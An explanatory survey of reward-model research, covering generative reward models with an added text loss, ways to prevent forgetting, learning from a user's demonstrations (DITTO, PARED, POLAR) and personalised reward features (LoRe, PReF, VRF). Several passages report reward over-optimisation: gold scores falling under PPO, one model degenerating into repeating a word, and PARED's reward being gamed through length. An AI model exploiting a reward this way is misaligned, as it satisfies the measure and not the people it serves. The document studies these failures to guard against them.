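Accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't show what happens when an algorithm searches for high scores. To test this, Yang and colleagues replaced human judges with a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback. They called its scores gold scores, and trained reward models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on 20,000 pairs it had labelled.

In the best-of-n test, Gemma-2B-it generated up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. As n grew, gold scores levelled off or fell for several of the other reward models but kept rising for GRM. With 7-billion-parameter reward models, the answers selected by GRM reached an average gold score of 1.5, against 0.5 for the ordinary model.

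The second test used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Gold scores under the other reward models began to fall early in training, and one language model ended up repeating the same word. The team had set the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model to zero, which makes this failure more likely than in ordinary use. Under GRM, the gold score rose with the training score. GPT-4o compared answers to 100 prompts and preferred the language model trained with GRM on 68 and the one trained with the ordinary reward model on 27, with 5 ties. With 7-billion-parameter reward models, the count was 73 to 21.

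Finally, the team reversed a quarter of the training labels at random. Most of the other reward models did worse under optimisation than they had with the original labels, while GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 and didn't drop much afterwards. This matters for personal data because people are inconsistent, and a few wrong labels among fifty could do a lot of damage. But random reversals are easier to handle than a person's systematic mistakes, and all these tests used thousands of pairs, enough for random errors to average out.

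### Why imitation helped here and not in 2023

The form of the loss doesn't explain the difference. Yang and colleagues found that the ordinary next-token loss worked just as well once they had adjusted its weight. No experiment has directly addressed the other possible explanations.

The choice of tests might explain part of the difference, since GRM's gains were largest on unfamiliar datasets. But Cheng and colleagues also tested their Helpful and Harmless models on WebGPT, which those models had not been trained on, and imitation in the customised stage hardly changed the result.

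The reward head is a better candidate. GRM starts with a random head, so there is distortion to prevent. In the 2023 customised stage, the head had already been trained in the general stage, much as in the head-first training that worked for Kumar and colleagues. There would be less distortion to prevent, and indeed accuracy on Helpful and Harmless fell by less than a point without any imitation. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* shows that a trained head can matter a lot when data is scarce. Starting from one made a difference of at most 0.3 points at 2 billion parameters, but 7 points at 4 billion, where 2,400 pairs weren't enough to reach the best result.

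This explanation of the 2023 results is conjecture, and one result counts against it. Cheng and colleagues' general stage also began with a random head, yet imitation lowered accuracy on WebGPT, so a random head can't be the only condition for imitation to help.

The weight of the loss may be another explanation. GRM's setting corresponds to an ordinary imitation coefficient of about 0.001, and Cheng and colleagues used 0.1 and 1. If their program summed the token losses, even their smaller coefficient was about a hundred times GRM's. Yang and colleagues found that raising α from 0.01 to 0.1 already weakened results on unfamiliar data. If the 2023 program averaged the losses, the two settings are much closer. In the earlier example of a 200-token response with an average loss of 1 and a ranking loss of 0.4, imitation contributes about 0.2 to GRM's loss and 0.1 to the 2023 loss with the smaller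 coefficient, so the weight explains little. The published material doesn't establish whether the program summed or averaged the losses.

The 2024 experiments also started from instruction-tuned models, made two passes over the data and updated only a small set of added weights. No study has changed these factors one at a time.

### Other ways to protect a reward model

A text-generation loss is attractive for the personalisation stage because it uses responses the developer already has. The alternatives differ mostly in what they require besides these responses.

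| Protection | What the developer needs besides the customised pairs |
|---|---|
| Imitation loss | Nothing |
| Small learning rate or low-rank update | Nothing |
| Anchoring the hidden states | A frozen copy of the model during training |
| Replay | The original general pairs, or a substitute |
| Merging weights | A second model fine-tuned from the same base |

Replay, which mixes general preference pairs into the personalised stage, is the most direct protection. It requires the developer to still have access to those pairs, and it pulls the reward model of a user with unusual tastes back towards majority preferences.

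Public text might partly substitute for preferred responses. Yang and colleagues trained the language head on web pages, scientific papers and books instead, using as many texts as they had preference pairs. With 400,000 pairs, the results matched normal GRM. With 40,000, accuracy on HHH-Alignment was 74.5%, halfway between the ordinary model's 70.3% and normal GRM's 78.7%. Some of the benefit therefore doesn't come from imitating preferred responses. The experiment had only one stage, so it didn't test whether public text prevents forgetting in a second one.

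A small learning rate limits how far the weights can move in a given number of updates. According to the theory of feature distortion, it could work well after a general stage, when the head needs only small corrections, but it won't fix the damage from a randomly initialised head.

Low-rank updates instead limit the kind of change. The developer freezes each large weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. At rank 32, a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns needs about 262,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. *FLoRA* (2025), a robotics paper, proposes this method for adapting a reward model to a new style of behaviour. After ordinary fine-tuning on a few preferences, a reward model for closing a drawer gave high rewards in only a narrow range of situations, and a robot trained on those rewards learned to avoid the left side of the drawer. *FLoRA* calls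 this catastrophic reward forgetting.

Low-rank updates alone may not be enough to protect a model's language ability. The main 2024 experiments used them for both the ordinary reward models and GRM, and the text loss still made a large difference.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, constrain the hidden states more directly. Their method, ANCHOR, penalises the average squared distance between the model's hidden states and those of a frozen copy, measured on the response tokens. They used it to train 8-billion-parameter reward models on labels from much smaller reward models, with low-rank updates throughout, and tested on datasets of the same general kind. ANCHOR was best or tied in 41 of 60 comparisons. It didn't always transfer, and one model trained on HelpSteer3 was 2.6 points less accurate than its teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs. None of the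 methods it was compared with used an imitation loss. For personalisation, the frozen copy could be the general reward model, though a penalty strong enough to prevent forgetting might also prevent the model from learning the user's taste.

Merging takes a different route and trains no reward model on the new domain at all. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, start from a general reward model and a language model that someone has fine-tuned on, say, mathematics. Both must come from the same pretrained model. Each weight in the shared layers becomes

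θ_merged = λ θ_language + (1 − λ) θ_reward

and the merged model keeps the original reward head. With λ = 0.35, a weight of 0.30 in the mathematics model and 0.10 in the reward model becomes 0.17.

Merging a LLaMA-2 reward model with MAmmoTH, a mathematics model, raised its accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics pairs from 68.2% to 85.2%. Accuracy hardly changed on ordinary chat, but fell from 47.6% to 44.7% on difficult chat pairs and from 44.6% to 43.8% on safety. When the reward model chose among 16 answers to each school mathematics problem, merging raised the share of correct choices from 35.3% to 40.5%.

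The developer still needs a few labelled pairs to choose λ, so Lin and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on those pairs would have worked as well. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the pairs from 84.4% to 90.2% but left accuracy on RewardBench mathematics almost unchanged at 68.7%. Training on a small customised set can therefore produce a good score on familiar pairs with very little improvement on others.

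The team tested only mathematics and code. Knowing mathematics helps a reward model recognise correct answers, but that is different from knowing that a user likes short answers. A developer could fine-tune a language model on a user's preferred responses and merge it with a general reward model, but the mathematics results don't show whether this would transfer the user's taste to the reward model. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) comes closer to individual users. It uses a user's or group's pairwise choices to estimate how to mix several language models, each fine-tuned for a different reward. The method requires all these models in advance, and it produces a model that writes answers instead of scoring them.

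### Later tests of the text loss

In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report much less favourable results for GRM. They varied the weight of its text loss from 0.01 to 10, using 40,000 pairs and a 2-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy on RewardBench ranged from about 45% to 65% and was always lower than the ordinary reward model's. They conclude that predicting text conflicts with learning to score.

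Most of those weights are far above the ones that Yang and colleagues recommend, so poor results there are unsurprising. The result at 0.01 is harder to dismiss. That weight would be about ten times GRM's real strength if the test used the ordinary next-token loss, but Zhang and colleagues say they strictly followed the original implementation. Their paper also reports GRM beating the ordinary model on RewardBench, but those scores come from the 2024 paper. For HHH-Alignment with 40,000 pairs, they list GRM at 75.1%, lower than the original 78.7% but 4.8 points above the ordinary model.

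The results under optimisation were also mixed. With PPO on familiar prompts, GRM's gold score rose quickly and then fell, whereas it had kept rising in the 2024 tests. When the reward model's training data came from a different source than the prompts, a 2-billion-parameter GRM did well under PPO, but its gold score in best-of-n fell as n increased. At 7 billion parameters, neither GRM nor the ordinary reward model showed a clear decline.

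The paper's own method uses the shared hidden states for a different second task, predicting ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. It scored 71.0% on RewardBench with 40,000 pairs, against 69.5% for the best version of GRM. If this result holds, text prediction is only one of several tasks that can keep a reward model's features from becoming too narrow. However, such ratings are expensive, and few users would supply them.

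Text-generation training can also come first instead of running alongside the ranking loss. *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) first trains a model to write two responses to each prompt, without using preference labels, and then trains it to name the better of two responses. With an 8-billion-parameter base, the model scored 5.1 points higher on RewardBench than one trained only to name the better response. That gain also includes the effect of label smoothing, which the team considers critical, so it doesn't measure the text stage alone.

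These studies don't show whether a text loss helps in the customised stage. The later ones measure how a reward model generalises after one round of preference training, and none repeats the 2023 test of what the model forgets in a second round. The obvious experiment would be to rerun that customised stage with an imitation coefficient near 0.001 and compare general accuracy at the same level of customised accuracy. For the results to apply to individuals, the training set would also have to be far smaller than those in the 2024 paper, the smallest of which had 8,000 pairs.

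## Learning from a user's own preferred responses without comparisons

The customised reward models described so far learned from preference pairs, each containing a preferred response and a rejected one. Many people have no such pairs but do have examples of what they like, such as emails they wrote or chatbot drafts they edited until they were happy. Researchers call these texts demonstrations. Because demonstrations don't include rejected responses, the ranking loss has nothing to compare them with. Developers can have a language model write the rejected responses.

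### From a few examples to many comparisons

The obvious alternative is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the language model on the demonstrations with the next-token loss. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues note in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024) that fine-tuning can take around 1,000 examples, far more than most people would write. With seven examples, a model can reach a low loss by memorising them, which doesn't help it write new ones. The loss also doesn't specifically penalise the model's own habits.

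A developer can create preference pairs from a user's own writing by marking it as preferred and a language model's version as rejected. For example, one of the researchers announced a lab outing for ice cream with an email that began "ATTENTION!!! VERY URGENT!!", where a model would probably write a polite paragraph. The user doesn't have to provide anything more, and the model can write as many rejected versions as the developer wants.

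Shaikh and colleagues' method, DITTO, repeats this while the model improves:

1. Fine-tune the language model briefly on the demonstrations, stopping before it memorises them. Keep a copy as the reference model.
2. Have the current model write 10 responses to each demonstration's prompt.
3. Rank the demonstrations above all the model's responses, and responses from later rounds above those from earlier rounds.
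4. Draw training pairs from this ranking. About 70% set a demonstration against a current response, 20% set a demonstration against an earlier response, and 10% set a later response against an earlier one.
5. Update the model on these pairs for 10 steps, then return to step 2.

The updates use the DPO loss,

−log σ(α log [π(y_good|x) / π_ref(y_good|x)] − α log [π(y_bad|x) / π_ref(y_bad|x)])

where π is the current model, π_ref is the reference model and α is 0.05. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of a demonstration by 10 and lowered that of a sampled response by 10. The difference inside the brackets is 0.05 × 20 = 1, so the model gives the manufactured label a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31.

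The main experiments used seven demonstrations and 40 update steps, or four rounds. That gives 280 sampled responses, each of which can be paired with its demonstration. Responses from different rounds can form up to 4,200 more pairs, but all the information about the user still comes from the seven demonstrations.

Ranking later responses above earlier ones assumes that the model gets better each round, which the theory doesn't guarantee. These comparisons mattered little in one test, where removing them lowered DITTO's win rate (the share of head-to-head matchups it won) from 70.1% to 68.1%. Sampling all the rejected responses at the start lowered it to 57.3%, and replacing the reference model each round lowered it to 45.8%. Fresh samples show the model's current mistakes, while the fixed reference model seems to limit overfitting.

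DITTO trains the language model directly and produces no separate reward model. Its loss implies a reward, α log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt, but Shaikh and colleagues evaluate only the text the model writes. Their win rates therefore can't be compared with the preference accuracies of the reward models in earlier experiments.

### Tests with 20 authors and 16 participants

The benchmark covered 10 students who wrote emails and blog posts and 10 authors of news articles. The team trained a separate version of Mistral 7B, an instruction-tuned model, for each author. GPT-4 then judged which of two generated texts sounded more like the author's real writing. When tested with one real text by the author and one by somebody else, GPT-4 chose correctly about 82% of the time.

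In a separate study, 16 participants each provided four emails, two for each of two tasks. They then compared emails the methods wrote for two other tasks, without knowing which method had written each one. The table shows win rates against the other methods, in per cent.

| Method | Students' writing | News articles | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 31.9 | 19.4 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4, prompt written by the participant | – | – | 46.9 |
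| GPT-4, demonstrations in the prompt | 63.9 | 53.7 | 51.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.8 | 73.9 | 55.5 |
| DITTO | 71.7 | 82.5 | 68.8 |

Fine-tuning worked well for some students and badly for others. Its win rate on their writing ranged from 18% to 86%, while DITTO's ranged from 58% to 82%. DITTO's lead was statistically significant in every comparison except against GPT-4 with demonstrations on the students' writing.

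The participants made 320 comparisons. Each method appeared in 128 of them, of which DITTO won 88 and fine-tuning won 71. If the comparisons were independent, DITTO's win rate would have a standard error of about 4 points. The true error is probably larger, because each participant judged each method eight times. Many participants were PhD students who knew how to prompt language models, so the comparison with their own prompts was a fairly hard test, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary users.

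Compared with a single demonstration, three raised the win rate by about 12% in relative terms and seven by about 15%. In one trial, a researcher labelled 500 preference pairs and also wrote four demonstrations. Training on the 500 pairs did not match DITTO with the four demonstrations, even when the pairs came from a model already fine-tuned on those demonstrations. If neither response in a pair sounds like the user, a model can learn little about how the user writes from the choice between them. The trial involved one person, and the results were judged on only 20 pairs of texts, so it is weak evidence that fifty pairs from a user may be less useful than a few good examples.

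DITTO also causes forgetting. For one randomly chosen author, the share of programming problems that the model solved fell from 31% to 13%, and some models replied that they had no idea how to write code. The training produced only a low-rank update, which a developer can switch off. When the original model classified which tasks needed the update, the score returned to 31%. This fix requires no change to the training, but it helps only when the tasks are easy to separate. A request for code with comments in the user's own style would need both versions of the model at once.

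### An explicit reward from eight features

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) uses the same kind of comparison to build a reward that developers can inspect. Its method, PARED, describes each response with eight numbers: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, the shares of five topics, and the length in tokens. A small classifier then learns to tell demonstrations from the model's own responses. It also uses the squares and products of these numbers, so it has 44 weights and a constant, compared with billions of weights in an ordinary reward model.

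If D is the classifier's estimated probability that a response is a demonstration, the reward is log D. A response with D = 0.8 gets −0.22, and one with D = 0.2 gets −1.61. Reinforcement learning can then train the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. As the model's responses change, PARED refits the classifier on recent ones.

The experiments have two audiences, adults and children. GPT-5.1, rather than people, wrote the demonstrations. It answered each prompt twice, once with instructions suited to adults and once with stricter instructions suited to children. Each audience has its own classifier, but a single language model serves both, and the intended audience is specified in its input.

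Wiliński and colleagues first tested the reward by using it to select the best of 16 responses from GPT-OSS-20B, an open model. The classifier had scored a demonstration above a response from this model in 83% of random pairs for adults and 91% for children. The benefit for selection was much smaller. Another language model acting as judge preferred the selected response to a random alternative in 54.1% of decided cases for adults, which could be chance, and 62.7% for children. Telling GPT-5.1 from GPT-OSS-20B is easier than ranking 16 similar responses by the same model.

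Reinforcement learning gave larger gains. The next table shows percentage win rates against the original Qwen2.5-3B model after training on 4,000 demonstrations, excluding ties. "Direct reward" means optimising the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores without a classifier.

| Training | Adults | Children | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 71.9 | 85.8 | 79.0 |
| PARED alone | 75.3 | 68.7 | 72.1 |
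| Fine-tuning, then direct reward | 68.6 | 79.0 | 73.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 75.9 | 87.9 | 82.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 80.1 | 91.5 | 85.8 |

PARED alone did worse than plain fine-tuning, but applying it after fine-tuning improved results for both audiences. DPO depended even more on fine-tuning first, reaching only 46.9% without it. It used demonstrations as preferred responses and saved model responses as rejected ones, much like DITTO without the repeated sampling.

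With 500 demonstrations, fine-tuning scored 57.9% and PARED scored about 65%, whether or not fine-tuning came first. PARED compared less favourably on a different model, Gemma 3, with 4,000 demonstrations. Fine-tuning followed by PARED reached 61.8%, while fine-tuning followed by the direct reward reached 75.9%. For Gemma 3, learning what distinguished the demonstrations was less useful than asking directly for helpful and harmless answers.

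The two-audience test shows that one language model can follow two different rewards, but not that PARED could learn an individual's taste. Even the smaller experiment had 250 demonstrations per audience, while a user with seven texts would have fewer texts than the classifier has weights. None of the eight features measures humour or tone either, so the reward would miss most of what makes the ice-cream email distinctive.

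### Scoring closeness to a reference

Another approach trains one reward model to judge how closely a response matches any example it is given. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a model, POLAR. It takes a prompt, a reference response and a candidate response, and scores the candidate.

The general stage needs no human judgments. One language model continues a piece of text twice, as a₁ and a₂, and a different model continues the same text once, as b. With a₁ as the reference, POLAR learns to score a₂ above b:

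−log σ(r(x, a₁, a₂) − r(x, a₁, b))

The continuations came from 184 language models and training checkpoints, and totalled 3.6 trillion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR. A second stage used 150,000 prompts, each with three responses that people had ranked. The best response served as the reference, and POLAR learned to score the second-best above the worst.

On a test of human preferences, the second stage raised the score of a 1.8-billion-parameter POLAR model from 66.3% to 74.0%. A standard measure of similarity in meaning scored 65.5%, close to POLAR's score after the general stage alone, so recognising a model's style predicts people's preferences about as well as recognising similar content. A conventional reward model with 27 billion parameters scored 72.4% without a reference. POLAR had the advantage of being given the best response as a reference, but the conventional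 model scored slightly lower when it was given that response too.

Dou and colleagues also compared two ways of using the same reference answers. Training an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate them directly left its average score on 20 benchmarks almost unchanged, at 56.4%. Reinforcement learning with POLAR raised it to 63.2%. The same procedure without POLAR's general stage reached 60.8%, so the references and the general stage both contributed.

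In one published example, the question is how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the reference answer is three. An identical answer scored 0.69, and the same answer in slightly different words scored −1.34. A correct answer that first spelled out the word scored −6.48, while a wrong answer worded like the reference scored −9.52. Correctness mattered most, but correct answers still lost many points when their form differed from the reference.

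POLAR could be personalised by using the user's own response as the reference, without retraining it for each user. But it needs a reference for every prompt, and a user who had already written the answer would seldom need the model. Dou and colleagues report early signs that a reference from a different prompt can work if the reasoning is similar. They tested general preferences, not individual users, and their second stage trained POLAR on what most people consider a good match.

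*PersRM-R1* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for a matching prompt by using one or a few samples of the user's other writing. Its reward model writes out a comparison of style and then scores two responses. The training data were about 17,200 pairs built from the work of 63 authors. The preferred texts were other pieces by the same author or copies with a few synonyms swapped in. The rejected texts came from other authors or from a language model, which sometimes wrote off-topic text and sometimes tried to imitate the author. Li, Chen and colleagues report that the model outperforms others of similar size and matches much larger ones on authors it has not seen. However, the main test set had only five authors, and a response that resembles a user's writing may not please them, since someone who writes long emails may still want short answers.

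### Differences the user doesn't care about

In manufactured comparisons, every difference between the user's text and the model's counts as a reason for the preference. But the user may have written a short email because they were in a hurry, or made a spelling mistake they would gladly correct. A model trained on these comparisons can't distinguish such accidents from the user's actual preferences.

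Wiliński and colleagues give a formula that makes the problem precise. If a flexible reward model learns to rank demonstrations above a model's responses, its best possible score orders responses by

log μ(y|x) − log ν(y|x)

where μ is the probability that the source of the demonstrations would produce the response, and ν is the probability that the model would. Suppose a greeting appears in 80% of a user's emails and 20% of the model's. If nothing else differs, using it adds log 4, or about 1.39, to the score, whether or not the user cares about greetings. If 95% of both sets of emails are polite, politeness adds nothing, even if the user would be furious at a rude one.

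Small samples make this worse. If 500 unrelated features each appeared in half of a user's emails by chance, an average of about four would appear in all seven demonstrations and look like firm habits.

PARED's experiments show that the classifier learned partly to recognise which model wrote a text. It ranked GPT-5.1's demonstrations above GPT-OSS-20B's responses in 87.5% of pairs. When GPT-5.1 wrote both texts, one with the audience instructions and one without, the figure fell to 67.6%. Much of the original success must therefore have come from differences between the two models. Askell and colleagues suspected a similar shortcut in 2021 when they trained on pairs of human-written and machine-written texts.

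Shaikh and colleagues answer a narrower objection, that a user's demonstration may not be better than every sampled response. Their argument assumes only that the demonstrations are better on average. By a standard inequality, the average loss over individual pairs is at least as large as the loss on the average difference in reward, so reducing the first also limits the second. This makes occasional wrong labels less worrying, but it doesn't show that the model learns relevant differences rather than irrelevant ones. The participants' preference for DITTO is better evidence, since they judged new emails themselves. It shows that what the model learned was useful overall, though it may also have learned some harmless quirks.

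Other methods try to remove the irrelevant differences. According to Wiliński and colleagues, an earlier method called Inverse-RLignment replaces the demonstrations with responses from a model fine-tuned on them. Both sides of each comparison are then machine-written, which makes their origin harder to detect. *PersRM-R1* instead uses two kinds of rejected text. Texts by other people prevent the reward model from succeeding just by recognising human writing, and imitations keep it from relying only on the most obvious features of an author's style.

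PARED limits the reward to features chosen by a developer, which makes it easier to see some of the shortcuts a model can take to raise its reward. In one run, Wiliński and colleagues did not refit the classifier after fine-tuning, and the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens. The classifier's weights showed that it rewarded length, and by the end it scored the model's responses above the demonstrations in about 92% of pairs. Refitting kept the average near 650 tokens and raised the win rate from 58.1% to 85.8%.

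Refitting stops the model from exaggerating a feature, but it still pulls the model towards the demonstrations, even if their length doesn't matter to the user. Removing length from the features is simpler and worked about as well, with a win rate of 83.7% without refitting and 84.6% with it. But the developer must first decide which features are irrelevant, and the user may be the only person who knows which ones are irrelevant to their own taste.

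### The contrast with an added imitation loss

In the 2023 customised stage, the ranking loss used pairs that were already labelled, and imitation was an optional addition. DITTO and PARED instead derive the labels from the user's responses, and next-token training is mainly preparation.

A developer could combine the two approaches by starting from a general reward model and using manufactured pairs in the customised stage. Cheng and colleagues' simulated pairs already came close to this, so the same objection applies to their reward models' high customised accuracy.

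## Shared reward features with a few weights for each user

Cheng and colleagues retrained all 7 billion weights of a reward model for each domain. A developer can instead train the large part of the model once, on comparisons by many users, and then fit only a few numbers for each new user. The large part, φ, turns a prompt x and a response y into a short list of scores called reward features. The user's score is a weighted sum of these features:

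r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y)

where w_u is the list of user weights. PARED also builds its reward from a short list of features, but its developers chose them. Here the features come from people's comparisons, so nobody has to name them in advance.

### Fitting a user's weights

Training still has two stages. In the first, the developer uses the ranking loss to fit the shared features and every training user's weights together, so each comparison must be labelled with the user who made it. In the second, the developer freezes the features and uses the same loss to fit a new user's weights, w. The loss then depends on each pair only through d, the features of the preferred response minus those of the other response. The model gives the user's choice a probability of σ(w · d).

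Suppose there are two features, detail and warmth, and a new user starts with weights of 0.2 and 0.6. The user chooses a response that scores 1.0 higher on detail and 0.5 lower on warmth than the alternative, so the feature difference d is (1.0, −0.5). The reward gap is 0.2 × 1.0 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.1, which gives the user's choice a probability of 0.475. A gradient step adds d to the weights, multiplied by the step size and by 0.525, the probability the model gave the rejected response. With a step size of 1, the weights become 0.725 and 0.338. The reward gap for the same pair is then 0.556, and the probability of the user's choice rises to 0.64.

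The step also changes predictions for pairs the user has never seen. For a response that is 1.0 higher on detail and 1.0 lower on warmth than the other, the predicted probability that the user prefers it rises from 0.40 to 0.60.

Using only a few weights for each user helps because it limits what the model can fit. A reward head with 4,096 weights can usually reproduce any set of answers to 50 pairs, even random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it has learned the user's preferences. With six features, the model can produce at most about 4.3 million of the 1.1 quadrillion possible sets of answers. If one of these matches the user's 50 choices, the model has probably found a real pattern in them.

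The second stage doesn't change the features, so it can't cause forgetting in them. Restoring the old weights restores the old scores exactly, and one user's data doesn't affect another user's scores. But the personal score can still do badly on general pairs. If one feature captures factual accuracy and a user's few comparisons happen to give it a weight near zero, accuracy will barely affect the score even though the feature is intact.

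A partial safeguard is to require each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. Then, if every feature scores one response above another, every user's reward does too. However, this also prevents users from reversing a feature, so someone who dislikes warmth needs a separate feature that rewards coolness.

### Learning the features from many raters

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) replaced the final layer of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with several outputs, one for each feature. They used simulated users to control how much people disagreed. Each user either liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs, which gives 8,192 possible users. The reward model had to learn its own features from the users' choices on about 61,000 pairs, without access to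 the 13 properties.

With 32 features and 10 comparisons from each of 500 new users, the model predicted about 70% of their choices. It adapted well with 30 comparisons, and more comparisons helped only slightly. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, with the same 10 comparisons in their prompts, did no better than chance. Both might do better with real users, because language models have much more information about why people like short answers than about why someone would like adverbs.

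Ten comparisons can't determine 32 weights, so many different sets of weights would have fitted each user's choices perfectly. The small number of weights therefore can't fully explain the model's success. Training on many users probably also shaped the features so that gradient descent usually finds good weights.

Barreto and colleagues also trained an ordinary reward model on the same pairs without distinguishing between raters, then refitted its final layer to each new user. Refitting worked no better than leaving the model unchanged. They conclude that features learned from pooled judgments can't capture the differences between users. If that is right, the general stages of 2021 and 2023 prepared the models poorly for learning personal preferences, because they discarded the raters' identities.

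The number of weights might also explain the failure. The final layer of that Gemma model has about 2,000 weights, far too many to fit with 10 comparisons. The hidden states could have contained information about how users differ that so little data couldn't reveal.

The team also tested whether better predictions lead to better response choices. Two larger Gemma models wrote 40 responses to each prompt, and the personalised reward model selected one after 30 comparisons from the user. Its selections beat the ordinary reward model's, and the margin grew with the number of responses available.

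In a more realistic test, existing reward models trained on human judgments stood in for users. The team trained on all but one of them, then adapted to the last with 50 comparisons. The feature model matched or beat the ordinary one in most cases. However, the team had kept only pairs on which at least three of these simulated users disagreed with the majority, so the test contained more disagreement than ordinary data would.

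### More raters or more comparisons from each

A developer with a fixed budget must decide how many raters to recruit and how many comparisons to ask of each. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on how far a model's loss on the training data can lie from its expected loss on the whole population of users. For m raters with n comparisons each, the difference is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

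(1 / 3m) [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within / n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ)

V_within is the variance of the loss across one user's comparisons, averaged over users, and V_between is the variance of users' average losses. The loss runs from 0 to 1. Adding comparisons per user reduces only the effect of V_within, while adding users reduces the effect of both. The table gives the bound for δ = 0.05, using illustrative variances of V_within = 0.04 and V_between = 0.01.

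| Raters | Comparisons per rater | Total comparisons | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.150 |
| 20 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.148 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.047 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.020 |

Asking 20 raters more questions does not add people to the sample. Spreading the same 1,000 comparisons over 100 raters instead of 20 reduces the bound by more than two thirds.

Under the formula, one comparison per rater is best, but nobody can estimate a rater's weights from a single choice. Barreto and colleagues' extension of the theory to adaptation assumes extra comparisons from each user for fitting the weights. This first bound applies only to a model fixed in advance. For a model selected by training, g grows with the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different models that training could have produced. Telling users apart increases that number, so if everyone has the same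 preferences, a personalised model may need more data than an ordinary one to do as well.

### Low-rank reward models and conflicting results

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), short for low-rank reward modelling, presents nearly the same method, developed at about the same time. A table of users' scores, with a row for every user and a column for every possible response, has low rank if every row is a mixture of the same few basic rows. A developer can then reconstruct a user's whole row from a few comparisons.

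LoRe keeps an existing reward model frozen and learns a single matrix that reduces the 4,096 numbers in the model's hidden state to a few features. Each user's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Although the existing model had not learned to tell users apart, its hidden states evidently contained useful information about their differences. This supports the idea that Barreto and colleagues' refitted final layer failed because it had too many weights.

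Lee and colleagues later reran LoRe for their own paper. The table compares the percentage accuracy each paper reports when predicting new users' preferences. Each pair of numbers lists an ordinary reward model first and LoRe second.

| Test | Comparisons per new user | Bose and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM (simulated users, most diverse setting) | 9 in both | 86.4 → 93.3 | 90.5 → 88.6 |
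| Reddit summaries, 150 comparisons per training user | 50 in both | 64.3 → 66.7 | 60.4 → 61.0 |
| PRISM | 3.9 and 9.6 | 61.0 → 71.0 | 60.2 → 59.7 |

Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe gained 10 points on PRISM from about four comparisons, which would be remarkable, but Lee and colleagues found no gain with more than twice as many. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, while Bose and colleagues used frozen hidden states from a reward model. The two teams also divided the users differently. Yet the ordinary reward models scored about the same in both papers, so the test was probably about equally hard for both teams. That makes the 11-point difference in LoRe's accuracy difficult to explain. On the Reddit summaries, LoRe was ahead in both papers, but the 0.6-point lead in the later paper is within the reported error.

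### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

In the example with two features, the first comparison gave no information about some pairs of responses. If one response was 0.5 higher on detail and 1.0 higher on warmth than the other, its lead was 0.7 both before and after the gradient step. A pair like that would therefore be a good one to ask the user about next.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a method called PReF. After each answer, PReF asks the user to compare the two responses whose difference in predicted score is most uncertain given the answers so far. It also penalises large weights, which keeps its estimate of the user's weights stable when there are few answers. With 15 questions chosen this way, it predicted preferences about as well as with more than 40 random ones. In a related approach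 from robotics, described in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot detects which features its training data left undetermined and asks about those.

PReF's features are hard to learn because the data doesn't determine them uniquely. If every value of a feature doubles and every user's weight on it halves, all the scores stay the same. Features can also be mixed together in more complicated ways without changing the scores, as long as the weights change to compensate. A developer can't assume that the first feature means "detail" just because some high-scoring responses are detailed, so it's risky to set a user's weight on a supposed safety feature by hand.

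Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer made 15 comparisons to fit the weights, then 15 more between a GPT-4o answer and a personalised version of it. The volunteers chose the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The features therefore carried over to real people to some extent, even though they came entirely from simulated users with traits such as a taste for long or short answers.

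Some of the gain may be unrelated to personal taste, since the rewriting could have made changes that most people like. Showing each volunteer an answer tailored to somebody else would have tested this, but the study had no such control.

### Keeping the uncertainty about a user

User weights are a best guess, and nothing in the numbers themselves shows whether they come from 3 comparisons or 300. In April 2026, Lee and colleagues proposed variational reward factorisation (VRF), which represents each user as a probability distribution. It works as follows:

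1. A small network converts each of the user's comparisons into an estimate of their taste, as a position in a 64-dimensional space with a standard deviation for each dimension.
2. VRF combines these estimates and gives more weight to the more certain ones. In one dimension, an estimate of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and an estimate of 0 with a standard deviation of 1.0 combine to 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.45.
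3. Each reward feature has a distribution of its own in the same space. The closer it is to the user's distribution, in both position and spread, the larger the user's weight on that feature.
4. The weights add up to 1, and the reward is the usual weighted sum.

Adding a new user therefore requires no fitting. Calculating the weights takes 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that use gradient descent, not counting the time the language model takes to process the comparisons.

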